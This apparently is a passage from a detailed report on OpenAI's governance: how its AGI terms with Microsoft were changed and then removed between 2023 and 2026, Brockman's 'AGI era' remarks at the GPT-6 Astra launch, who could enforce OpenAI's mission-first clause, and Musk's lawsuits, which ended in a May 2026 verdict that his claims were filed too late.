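The board could not sustain its decision to fire Altman. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft quickly prepared a new subsidiary to hire them, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. OpenAI announced Altman's return on November 21. A board that declared AGI against the wishes of Microsoft and the staff could have faced the same pressure, even if its decision was legally sound.

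Microsoft also influenced who would make any future decision about AGI. While Altman was negotiating his return, he asked Nadella and Scott about possible directors. Nadella said no to one candidate, and Scott gave another a "strong no". GeekWire compared Microsoft's role to a "shadow veto". Critics had thought the AGI decision too important for a board of six, and the new board initially had only three members, Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

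## How the AGI terms with Microsoft were changed and then removed

The directors who took over after Altman's firing inherited the power to declare AGI, which OpenAI has never announced using. Over the next two and a half years, the company gave up most of that power in negotiations with Microsoft. In 2023, the two companies reportedly tied AGI to a profit figure. In October 2025 they agreed that a panel of experts would check any declaration of AGI, and in April 2026 they replaced the main AGI conditions with fixed dates.

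### The $100 billion profit test of 2023

The 2019 contract defined AGI by the work a system could do. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement used a financial test instead. Under that test, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. Documents that OpenAI gave to investors put the total at about $100 billion, according to a TechCrunch summary that Willison quotes.

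The figure in the profit test seems to be the sum of the early investors' caps, the most that OpenAI could owe them in total. The 2019 terms would have let the board keep OpenAI's best technology from Microsoft before Microsoft had received any return. Under the profit test, Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI had systems that could earn enough to pay the early investors in full.

Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* calls this "a payout threshold rather than a capability one", which is mostly right. A system could outperform people at most work and still earn little because competitors sold similar systems cheaply. A weaker system could reach the threshold by attracting enough subscribers. OpenAI could also have made the threshold harder to reach by giving its technology away, which its mission might have favored.

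The reported test depended on a forecast of what OpenAI's systems could earn, rather than on money already earned. If a product made $10 billion a year in profit, the directors might say that it could generate $100 billion because they expected to sell it for ten years. Or they might expect a better model to replace it after two years, which would bring the total to only $20 billion. The published summary doesn't specify a time limit or which costs to subtract, so the test still left a lot of room for judgment.

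It is also unclear whether OpenAI's board applied the profit test on its own. Press accounts in 2025 described a separate standard, "sufficient AGI", which OpenAI could meet only with Microsoft's agreement. This may have been the profit test under another name, but the companies have not published the wording, and the term does not appear in any of their three joint announcements between October 2025 and April 2026.

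### The expert panel of October 2025

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a nonbinding memorandum in September 2025. *OpenAI’s deal with Microsoft could pave the way for a potential IPO* (Nolan, 2025) described the memorandum as removing some of the obstacles to a stock market listing. The companies announced the final agreement on October 28, the day OpenAI completed its corporate restructuring.

Under this agreement, OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. This protected Microsoft from a premature declaration but not from a late one, because OpenAI described no way for Microsoft or the panel to start the process if OpenAI didn't declare AGI.

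The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the companies had not disclosed who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how they defined AGI. Altman and Nadella made clear in a joint podcast that they had no shared definition or timeline. The contract did contain a definition, since the companies referred to it four months later, but they have not said whether it was the Charter's, the profit test or something new.

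Under the agreement, a declaration of AGI would also do much less damage to Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last through 2032 and cover models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". In the earlier example, Microsoft could therefore have used Models A, B and C, including the one the board called AGI.

A verified declaration of AGI would still have ended the exclusivity of Microsoft's license, its Azure cloud's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API (the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models), and OpenAI's obligation to share revenue with it. The revenue share lasted until the panel verified AGI, but the announcement said the exclusive rights lasted "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", which could mean the declaration, the verification or the technology itself.

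Under the deal, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, but the API stayed exclusive to Azure. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal ended Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights, which was only partly true.

The companies set a separate term for Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, which would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. "Research" meant the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop its models and systems, and it included models intended only for research or internal use. Microsoft kept its rights to model architecture, the code for running and fine-tuning models, and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), none of which counted as research. It is unclear from the announcement how these terms applied to the weights of a model that OpenAI used only internally, which seem to belong in both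 categories.

Microsoft also gained permission to pursue AGI alone or with other companies, which suggests that the earlier contract had restricted this. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, it would have to stay within limits on computing power. OpenAI wrote that these limits were far above what developers were using to train leading models at the time.

### The joint statement of February 2026

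On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion and that its cloud business would become the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. Customers and investors might reasonably have wondered whether Microsoft still had its exclusive rights.

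OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft responded the same day with a joint statement that nothing had changed in the exclusive license, the revenue share, the contract's definition of AGI or the procedure for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it. The panel was therefore still part of the agreement at the end of February. Foley writes that Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

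### What the April 2026 amendment changed

Two months later, on April 27, the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI's (2026) short list of the new terms does not contain the word AGI. Microsoft's license to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they would normally ship first on Azure. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" but subject to a total cap. Microsoft would stop paying a revenue share to OpenAI.

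| Microsoft's right | Announced in October 2025 | Announced in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| License to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of the license | Until AGI | Ended |
| Exclusive hosting of the API on Azure | Until AGI | Ended |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Rights to confidential research | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |

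Several writers concluded that the AGI clause was gone. The Verge called it dead, and Foley wrote that the phrase about technology progress meant the clause was gone. Willison concluded the same but added "as far as I can tell". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, another press report, called the phrase "an apparent reference" to the clause.

The inference is strong for the revenue share, because a payment that doesn't depend on technological progress can't stop when OpenAI reaches AGI. It is also strong for exclusivity, because Microsoft had already given up the exclusive rights that an AGI declaration would have ended.

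It is unclear from the April announcement whether the companies also removed the AGI condition on research rights. The announcement covers a license for "models and products", which the October agreement had treated separately from research. It is also unclear whether the contract still includes the panel. According to Tech Trenches, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, later told reporters at a product launch that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". He was in a good position to know, and his statement would cover research too, but it is weaker evidence than the contract itself.

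### Why both companies might prefer dates

Altman and Nadella had both played down the idea of AGI while their companies' contract still depended on it. In August 2025, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", and Nadella had expressed doubts about companies declaring their own AGI milestones. The Decoder describes a conversation in which Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They planned to "define what that means" when the time came, rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. Leaving the definition until later is reasonable in a research program, but would work poorly in a contract where the definition determines when one company can stop paying another.

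Under the October terms, a few experts' reading of a disputed definition could change OpenAI's payments to Microsoft by $30 billion in the following example. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the payments at 20 percent of revenue, so if OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year from 2027 through 2030, it would owe Microsoft $10 billion a year. Microsoft would receive $10 billion for this period if the panel verified AGI at the end of 2027, and $40 billion if the panel had still not done so by the end of 2030. This example ignores a provision that spread the payments over a longer time.

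OpenAI also risked having to make revenue share payments long after 2030. The October announcement gave no end date for the payments other than the panel's verification of AGI, so they could have continued for as long as the panel rejected OpenAI's declarations. In April, OpenAI gave up the chance to end the payments early in exchange for a firm end date and a cap.

The companies did not disclose the cap. PitchBook, a financial data company, puts it at $38 billion in its note *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) and expects OpenAI to reach it around 2028. At 20 percent of revenue, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. PitchBook also argues that without the cap, OpenAI would still be spending more cash than it generates when its infrastructure bills peak. If these figures are right, the cap may matter more to OpenAI than the 2030 date, because it would end the payments about two years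 earlier.

Predictable payments would also help OpenAI sell shares to the public. Investors could factor a date and a maximum amount into their valuation of the company, but they would have to guess when OpenAI might declare AGI and whether the panel would agree. A public listing would have made any declaration harder to handle, since investors might suspect OpenAI of calling a model AGI to save money.

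Microsoft no longer had to worry that OpenAI would threaten to declare AGI during negotiations. Microsoft also depended on OpenAI as a customer. According to Foley, it had a backlog of $625 billion in cloud orders, 45 percent of it (about $281 billion) from OpenAI. That was far more than the revenue share was likely to bring in. A long court fight over the meaning of AGI could have endangered those orders, and Microsoft had reason to accept a cap that helped OpenAI pay for them.

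The benefits of exclusivity had also become less clear. Wes Miller, an analyst at Foley's firm, thought the new terms could help distract regulators worried about Microsoft locking in customers. His colleague David Berry noted that Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and working with its rival Anthropic. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes a more direct trade in which Microsoft gave up exclusivity and no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of the revenue from reselling OpenAI's products.

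These reasons are partly guesswork, because the companies explained the change only in general terms. OpenAI wrote that the amendment would simplify the partnership and offer "flexibility, certainty, and a focus on delivering the benefits of AI broadly". Replacing a disputed threshold with dates is at least consistent with the aim of certainty.

### What Microsoft receives if OpenAI holds AGI back

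Although Microsoft's license now covered AGI, OpenAI could still keep a system from Microsoft by not selling it to anyone. Altman explained this at the Musk trial on May 12, 2026, two weeks after the amendment, when Microsoft's lawyer asked what rights the company would get if OpenAI did not commercialize AGI. Altman replied that Microsoft could commercialize only "to the extent that OpenAI commercializes itself or with other partners". If OpenAI held back some of its research for safety reasons, for example, "Microsoft doesn't get that either", he said, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

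Under the old arrangement, the board could have declared a system AGI, denied it to Microsoft and then sold it through OpenAI or a competitor. According to Altman, OpenAI can now withhold a system from Microsoft only if it also gives up selling that system itself. It could therefore still withhold a system for safety reasons, but not to gain a commercial advantage.

Altman's answer is harder to reconcile with the research rights that Microsoft received in October 2025, which covered models meant only for internal use. Microsoft may have been allowed to study those models and methods but not sell products based on them, or the April amendment may have changed the research rights. Altman was speaking from memory, in response to a friendly question. Microsoft was also a defendant, accused of helping OpenAI's leaders breach their duties to the charity, and its lawyer was trying to show that Microsoft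 had not taken control of OpenAI's technology. But Altman was under oath and describing a contract his company had just renegotiated.

### Brockman's claim in September 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI began releasing a model called GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman told reporters that AGI might already have arrived. He predicted that people would look back and place its creation at "about this time", perhaps with this model. When asked whether OpenAI had reached AGI, he answered, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He ended the briefing by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era."

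News outlets differed on how firmly Brockman had called Astra AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that he told journalists Astra qualified as AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he gave his personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Axios' account fits his quoted words better. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he thought the model that crossed most people's threshold could be the previous one, Astra or the next.

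Sources also disagree about where he made the "we're there" remark. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) attributes it to the Stratechery interview, while the Israeli news site ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת* reports it as an answer at the press briefing. Tech Trenches also places it at the launch.

OpenAI has not announced any determination by its board that it has achieved AGI. When a reporter asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler quotes the exchange from The New Stack, a technology news site, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Days earlier, Altman had told a podcast that AGI was "at best" a very poorly defined term and that he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing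 term, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

OpenAI also did not try to show that Astra met the Charter's definition. Its own test of economically valuable work, GDPval, covers tasks from 44 occupations. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that the launch materials left GDPval out. A high score would not have proved that Astra met the definition, because GDPval uses single tasks rather than whole jobs that last for months, but it would have been more relevant than the mathematics and hacking results OpenAI published.

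Under each version of the Microsoft terms, Brockman's personal opinion would not have been enough to change Microsoft's rights.

| Terms | What else would have had to happen | What Microsoft would then have lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract, as OpenAI described it in 2023 | The board decides that Astra is AGI | Its rights to Astra |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | OpenAI's systems become able to generate about $100 billion in profit, and Microsoft possibly has to agree | Probably its rights to Astra |
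| October 2025 agreement, confirmed in February 2026 | OpenAI declares AGI and the panel verifies it | Exclusivity, research rights and the revenue share, but not its license to Astra |
| April 2026 amendment | No announced term depends on AGI | Nothing, unless the research condition survived |

The profit test would probably have been the hardest to meet. PitchBook's 2026 note treats OpenAI as not yet generating more cash than it spent. OpenAI could have argued that Astra was capable of earning $100 billion over several years, but Microsoft would have had good grounds to question that forecast.

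Brockman's words would have caused the most trouble under the October 2025 terms. OpenAI had written only that the panel would act once AGI "is declared by OpenAI", without saying who had to declare it or in what form. If the company's president had welcomed reporters to the AGI era while those terms were in force, Microsoft would at least have wanted to know whether he was starting the process. The contract may have required written notice, as a careful one would.

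A verified AGI declaration could also have affected Microsoft's rights to models other than Astra. According to AGI Society, OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. If OpenAI intended that model only for research or internal use, it would have counted as research under the October terms. The declaration could then have ended Microsoft's rights to the stronger model while leaving its license to Astra in place.

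OpenAI has since proposed different thresholds. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay by Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, published on the chatbot's fourth anniversary, which calls for developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before their systems pass successive levels of capability. OpenAI favors measuring those levels with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. It wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The article doesn't mention a board decision that AGI has arrived.

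## Who could enforce the agreement, and what happened when people tried

OpenAI and Microsoft could rewrite the AGI terms because both had signed them. OpenAI's mission also mattered to the nonprofit's donors, the two attorneys general who supervised it as a charity, and the public, since OpenAI had promised to benefit all of humanity. These groups had not signed the operating agreement, so they could not sue as parties to it.

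| Possible enforcer | Legal position | What it could seek | Incentive to defend the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI nonprofit | Controlled the general partner | Direct control of the business and its officers | A charitable duty, but also a need for money and staff |
| Investors | Parties to the agreement | Payments owed, damages or a court order | Usually weak, since they wanted a return |
| Employees | Members of Aestas | The same, under the Aestas agreement | Mixed, since many held valuable units |
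| Attorneys general | Supervisors of charities | Court orders against directors, or protection of charitable assets | A public duty, but limited budgets |
| Donors | Usually no rights after an outright gift | An injunction or restitution, if the gift created a trust | Strong for some |
| IRS | Supervisor of the tax exemption | Loss of the exemption | Limited to whether the purpose is validly charitable |
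| The public | Usually no right to sue | Complaints to an attorney general | Spread across millions of people |

### The nonprofit and its directors

The nonprofit could enforce the mission without going to court. Its board could use the general partner to cancel a product, refuse a payout or dismiss the chief executive. If an investor demanded more than its cap, the general partner could refuse to pay and wait for the investor to sue.

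This control offered little protection if the directors neglected the mission. A director who objected could try to sue the others on the nonprofit's behalf, in what is called a derivative action. Aprill and colleagues think that even directors who had lost their seats might be able to do this. They add in a footnote, however, that Delaware allows only a charity's members to bring a derivative action. At many charities the directors are also the members, but the OpenAI nonprofit's 2015 certificate of incorporation, reproduced as an exhibit to Musk (2024), *Complaint*, provides that the corporation "shall not have any members". Unless OpenAI later changed this, probably no one was entitled to bring a derivative action.

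### Investors and employees

Investors had the clearest right to sue over the agreement, but mostly to protect their own money. They had much less reason to sue a general partner for putting profit ahead of the mission, and they would have had trouble showing harm if they did.

If OpenAI released a lucrative product over the objections of its safety staff, a limited partner could sue on the partnership's behalf under Delaware law. But the partnership would have made money from the release. The limited partner could argue instead that the general partner had broken a promise to each investor. It would then have to persuade a judge that the mission-first clause was a promise to investors, even though the 2019 notice describes the general partner's duty as one "to this mission", which is not a party that can sue.

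Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation was probably the investor most likely to care about such a claim. But Hoffman was also a director of the nonprofit for several years, so he could object much more easily in a board meeting.

Some employees had joined OpenAI because of its mission and were more likely than outsiders to know when the company was ignoring it, but they were badly placed to sue. Their contract was with Aestas, one step removed from the operating business, and anyone who left had to sign away most claims relating to Aestas or lose their units. An employee who challenged a product launch would have risked money for an order that might lower the value of everyone's holdings.

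### The attorneys general of Delaware and California

The Delaware attorney general can act to make sure the nonprofit keeps the assets it is entitled to and its directors carry out their duties, though an attorney general doesn't enforce a charity's contracts as a party to them. If the directors had let the general partner ignore the mission-first clause, the attorney general could have argued that they were failing to use a power they held for charitable purposes.

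California's authority is narrower than Delaware's. Aprill and colleagues write that California's attorney general may be able to protect charitable assets in the state, where OpenAI does much of its business, but that only Delaware decides questions about the nonprofit's internal affairs, such as who sits on the board.

Both offices had a stronger case when money or property was leaving the charity. The 2015 certificate irrevocably dedicates the nonprofit's property to its stated purposes. If the nonprofit closed, any assets left after paying its debts would have to go to another charity or to a government for a public purpose. A regulator can compare a sale price with an appraisal, but proving that a product launch put profit ahead of humanity is much harder. Aprill and colleagues point out that OpenAI's purposes offered no easily measurable result.

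They also described Delaware as "remarkably hands-off" with nonprofits and doubted that regulators with depleted budgets could do much. They wrote this in January 2024, before OpenAI's plan to restructure gave both attorneys general a reason to act. In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.5 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, wrote that the offer had probably focused the attorneys general on how much was at stake. Both set conditions on the restructuring later that year.

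### Donors and the public

People who give money to a charitable corporation usually lose control of the money. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which Aprill and colleagues quote, the Delaware Supreme Court explained that such a gift goes "outright to the corporation to be used for its corporate purposes". The attorney general, rather than the donor, normally enforces the corporation's duty to use the money for those purposes.

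A donor is in a stronger position if the gift created a charitable trust, in which the recipient holds property for a particular charitable use. A written gift agreement is the easiest way to show that it did. Without one, the donor has to rely on emails, conversations and what the charity was telling people at the time.

Members of the public have even less ability to enforce the agreement. Someone who hasn't signed a contract can sometimes enforce it as an intended beneficiary, but a judge would be very unlikely to give everyone that status because the notice mentions "all of humanity". Aprill and colleagues think a Delaware court could take the rare step of authorizing a private party to protect the charity if nobody else did.

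Delaware's partnership and LLC statutes let an operating agreement give rights to people who are not parties to it, so OpenAI could have given a university, a foundation or a panel of former directors the right to sue over the mission-first clause. The public pages and descriptions of its agreements don't mention anyone with that right.

### Two decisions compared

The same clause could therefore be a good defense for one decision and almost useless for challenging the opposite decision. For example, the board might have a model worth $2 billion a year in sales, and testers might think criminals could use it to attack hospitals.

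If the board holds the model back, the investors lose a large potential payout, and they can afford good lawyers if they decide to sue. The general partner would probably win by arguing that the investors agreed to put the mission first, that it had no obligation to make a profit, and that OpenAI told them both things on the cover of the contract.

If the board releases the model, the investors have no complaint. The nonprofit won't sue over its own decision. An employee, donor or hospital patient would first have to prove they had a right to sue over a breach of the mission. That leaves the attorneys general, who would have to show that the directors had breached their duties, not just made a choice the testers disliked. The directors could reply that the sales would pay for safety research, or that a less careful company would otherwise have released such a model first. Either argument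 might be sincere, and the mission is broad enough to support both.

The agreement let a board committed to the mission act on it, but left a less committed board mostly free to do as it liked, so outsiders depended almost entirely on who the directors were.

### What investors considered in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board fired Altman without asking OpenAI's investors, who had no vote on the matter. The investors wanted him back, and he told them he would want a new board and governance structure if he returned, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2023) cites.

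By the following Monday, some investors were working with lawyers to see whether they could sue the directors. Reuters' *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* (2023) reported that the investors feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars if the company collapsed.

Two law professors explained to Reuters why a lawsuit would be difficult. Minor Myers of the University of Connecticut said "there is nobody exactly who is in the seat of an injured investor". The investors could lose money, but the nonprofit's directors owed their duties to the nonprofit. Myers thought employees had more leverage over the board than the venture capitalists did.

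Paul Weitzel of the University of Nebraska said investors would have a "weak case" even if they found a way to sue. Directors have wide latitude to make business decisions, including bad ones, and OpenAI's use of a limited liability company could narrow their duties further. He added that boards can fire visionary founders, as Apple did with Steve Jobs in the 1980s.

Apple had no mission-first clause, and its board could still remove Steve Jobs, which complicates any claim that the clause protected OpenAI's directors. OpenAI's investors would have faced a hard case under ordinary law even without the clause. The clause made their case harder because they could not easily complain about lost profits after agreeing that OpenAI had no obligation to make any.

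OpenAI's side may have taken the threat more seriously. Musk alleged in his complaint that one of the company's lawyers told Helen Toner that she and the other directors could face claims for breaching their duties to investors if OpenAI fell apart. Toner considered this an attempt at intimidation, according to the complaint. Musk's account is secondhand because he was not present.

He argued that the board had never owed investors a fiduciary duty. That claim is close to what OpenAI had proposed in the 2018 term sheet, but it may be slightly too broad. Under *USACafes*, people who control a general partner can owe limited partners a duty not to enrich themselves at the partnership's expense. But nobody seems to have accused Toner of making money from Altman's removal, and a director could have understood the lawyer's warning to mean that she might have to defend a lawsuit she would probably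 win.

### How employees and Microsoft reversed the decision

Reuters reported that most of OpenAI's more than 700 employees were prepared to quit if the directors stayed. Microsoft told them they could join its new research group under Altman and Brockman at the same salary, so they had little to lose by quitting.

Aprill and colleagues remark that the employees' protest letter might have meant more if its signatories hadn't stood to make money from the planned share sale. That is fair, although people can want a payout and also believe that their board has made a terrible mistake.

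Microsoft had leverage of its own. According to Musk's complaint, Microsoft had paid only a fraction of the $10 billion it had committed to OpenAI, and it supplied the computing power OpenAI needed to operate. Nadella told an interviewer that week that Microsoft could continue the work if OpenAI disappeared, because "we have all the IP rights and all the capability". He was reassuring customers, so he had reason to sound confident. Still, Microsoft could hire OpenAI's staff and already had rights to the existing technology, so it could do without much of what the board controlled.

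Microsoft's leverage came from a license, a cloud contract and unpaid installments, not from its position as an investor under the operating agreement, where the mission-first clause applied. The agreement could stop investors from demanding a profit, but it couldn't stop employees from quitting, and their freedom to quit gave them leverage too.

The directors could have refused to reinstate Altman and kept legal control of a company with almost no employees left, but within four days they agreed to bring him back. The investors got what they wanted without testing their legal theories in court. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Microsoft later received a nonvoting observer's seat.

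The original decision also had no one to defend it. Aprill and colleagues doubted that the departing directors would have the will to fight the new board, even if they thought it had gone wrong. There may have been little legal basis for a challenge, because the nonprofit's own board had agreed to the reversal. A judge would have had to find that the directors breached their duties by giving in, even though refusing might have ended OpenAI's research.

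When the board fired Altman, it said that he had not been consistently candid with it. It never presented the firing as a choice between mission and profit, so the episode is an imperfect test of the mission-first clause. Toner later wrote that the issue was the board's ability to supervise the company, and denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI's work. Musk alleged that a breakthrough toward AGI was partly responsible, but only "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use when a plaintiff lacks direct knowledge.

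Supervision still mattered to the mission because the agreement relied on the board to decide when safety or the public interest should come before revenue, and directors can't do that well without honest information from the chief executive. The board had the right to dismiss him for this reason, but found within days that it could not sustain the dismissal.

### Musk's request for a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI

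On February 29, 2024, Musk sued Altman, Brockman and eight OpenAI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. He was neither an investor nor an employee, so he could not rely on the operating agreement. He relied instead on what he called the "Founding Agreement", under which OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AGI for humanity and would share its technology openly unless safety required otherwise.

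No single signed document contained this agreement. Musk argued that the parties had recorded it in the certificate of incorporation and in emails, including Altman's 2015 proposal for the laboratory. He claimed breach of contract, among other things, and described the public as an intended beneficiary of the agreement.

In his complaint, Musk asked the judge to declare that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's license. He asked for the same ruling on Q*, an unreleased OpenAI project known from press reports, and on other models in development. He conceded that it was "not clear what Q* is".

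Musk's evidence on GPT-4 consisted largely of exam results and a Microsoft research paper. The model had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th percentile on the verbal part of a graduate admissions test, and had received 77 percent on an advanced sommelier exam. Microsoft's researchers wrote in the paper that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early version of an AGI system.

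The same sentence of the paper calls that version "yet still incomplete", which OpenAI's lawyers would have pointed out. The exam scores had a more basic problem, because OpenAI's definition of AGI concerns economically valuable work, and a lawyer does much more than pass the bar exam. Musk wrote that GPT-4 was superior to humans on "a wide variety" of economically valuable tasks, but the definition requires a system to outperform them at "most" such work. Elsewhere in the complaint he described AGI more loosely, as a machine with intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human. GPT-4 comes much closer to meeting that description than to meeting the definition in Microsoft's contract.

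Musk also undermined his request by repeatedly stating that the nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI for the purposes of the license. If so, granting the request would have meant replacing the board's decision with the judge's. Musk answered that the board could no longer decide independently. He wrote that AGI would always be a day away, like "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*. He alleged that Altman had handpicked the new directors with Microsoft's blessing, that they lacked expertise in AI, and that they had every reason to put off a finding that would hurt Microsoft.

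This is the best part of Musk's argument, because a board that can preserve a license by never voting may need someone to force a vote. But to force one, a judge would probably have needed evidence that the directors had avoided the question in bad faith, and Musk sued only three months after the new board took over. He also had to explain why he could raise the matter, since the license was a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft.

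Microsoft was not a defendant. Courts are reluctant to interpret a contract without hearing from every company that signed it, and a ruling does not normally bind a company that took no part in the case. Microsoft could therefore have kept using GPT-4 and contested the contract's meaning in a separate lawsuit.

Winning on this point would have removed GPT-4 from Microsoft's license, but OpenAI could still have kept the model secret and sold it. Musk therefore asked separately for an order requiring OpenAI to keep making its research and technology available to the public.

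He dropped the state lawsuit in June 2024, before any judge had ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI.

### The federal case and the missing gift agreement

Musk filed a new lawsuit in federal court that August, and it went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. He later asked her for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped OpenAI from converting to a more conventional for-profit company before trial.

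On March 4, 2025, the judge refused to block OpenAI's conversion. The ruling depended largely on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, which would allow him to challenge the conversion. If he had simply donated the money, he had no standing, meaning no right to bring the claim. Fortune (2025) puts the gifts at around $45 million, while International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* puts them at $38 million.

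*What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, reports that no contract or gift agreement restricted how OpenAI could use the money. Musk relied on emails with Altman and Brockman about the founders' motives. The judge found the emails "highly suggestive" but insufficient on their own, and she noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. She called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

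But she also wrote that if there was a trust, the balance of equities "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs", meaning that letting the conversion go ahead would do more harm than pausing it. Fortune read this as a strong signal that she would be inclined to block OpenAI from freeing its business from the nonprofit board's control. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, read it more cautiously in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). He thought she had concluded that there might well be a trust and a serious flaw in the plan, but wanted more evidence before taking such an extreme step.

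This was the closest any outsider came to getting a court to keep the nonprofit in charge. An injunction would also have indirectly preserved the mission-first clause, which needed a controlling party that wanted to apply it. The obstacle was the lack of a written agreement. A donor who had given the same amount with a one-page agreement stating that the money was for a company under nonprofit control would have had a much better claim to be heard.

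In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reject Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment without a trial. She refused in January 2026 in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She found the evidence strong enough to need a trial but did not decide who was right. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026) notes that she also allowed a claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of fiduciary duty, but dismissed a claim that Microsoft had interfered with a contract.

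### The verdict of May 2026

When the trial opened in late April 2026, Musk's case against OpenAI had narrowed to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury's verdict would be advisory, so the judge could have rejected it (Fortune, 2026). She would then have decided on remedies in a second phase.

AGI came up constantly at the trial, but usually as part of OpenAI's mission. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had barred both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, according to The Information. The jury did not have to decide whether any OpenAI model was AGI.

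On May 18, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. She adopted the verdict in a written order two days later.

Fortune mentions a three-year time limit, but International Business Times reports cutoff dates that differed by claim: August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, so the first two dates imply limits of three and two years. The third probably applies to the claim against Microsoft, which he added that November.

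For his claims to be timely, Musk needed the limitations period to start late. His 2024 complaint dated OpenAI's breach to 2023, when it released GPT-4 and kept the design secret. But he had received the term sheet for OpenAI LP in August 2018, almost three years before the earliest cutoff, and OpenAI had announced the partnership publicly in March 2019. The jurors gave no reasons, so it is impossible to know how much these documents mattered, but the documents would at least have made it difficult for Musk to claim that the turn toward private investors had surprised him.

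According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language analysis of the case, the jurors first had to decide whether each claim was filed too late. If it was, they were to skip the remaining questions on the verdict form. They never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had breached it or whether Microsoft had helped.

Even a full verdict would have resolved little about the operating agreement, because Musk's case rested on his donations and no investor was seeking payment. The trial therefore did not decide whether the mission-first clause removed fiduciary duties to investors, whether anyone not party to the agreement could enforce it, or how closely a judge could examine a board decision on AGI. It also did not prevent the attorneys general from acting, because they were not parties to the case.

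### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. He argued that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", not whether they had. But he would have to win on the question of timing, and the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts usually defer to findings of fact, such as when a plaintiff learned about an alleged wrong.

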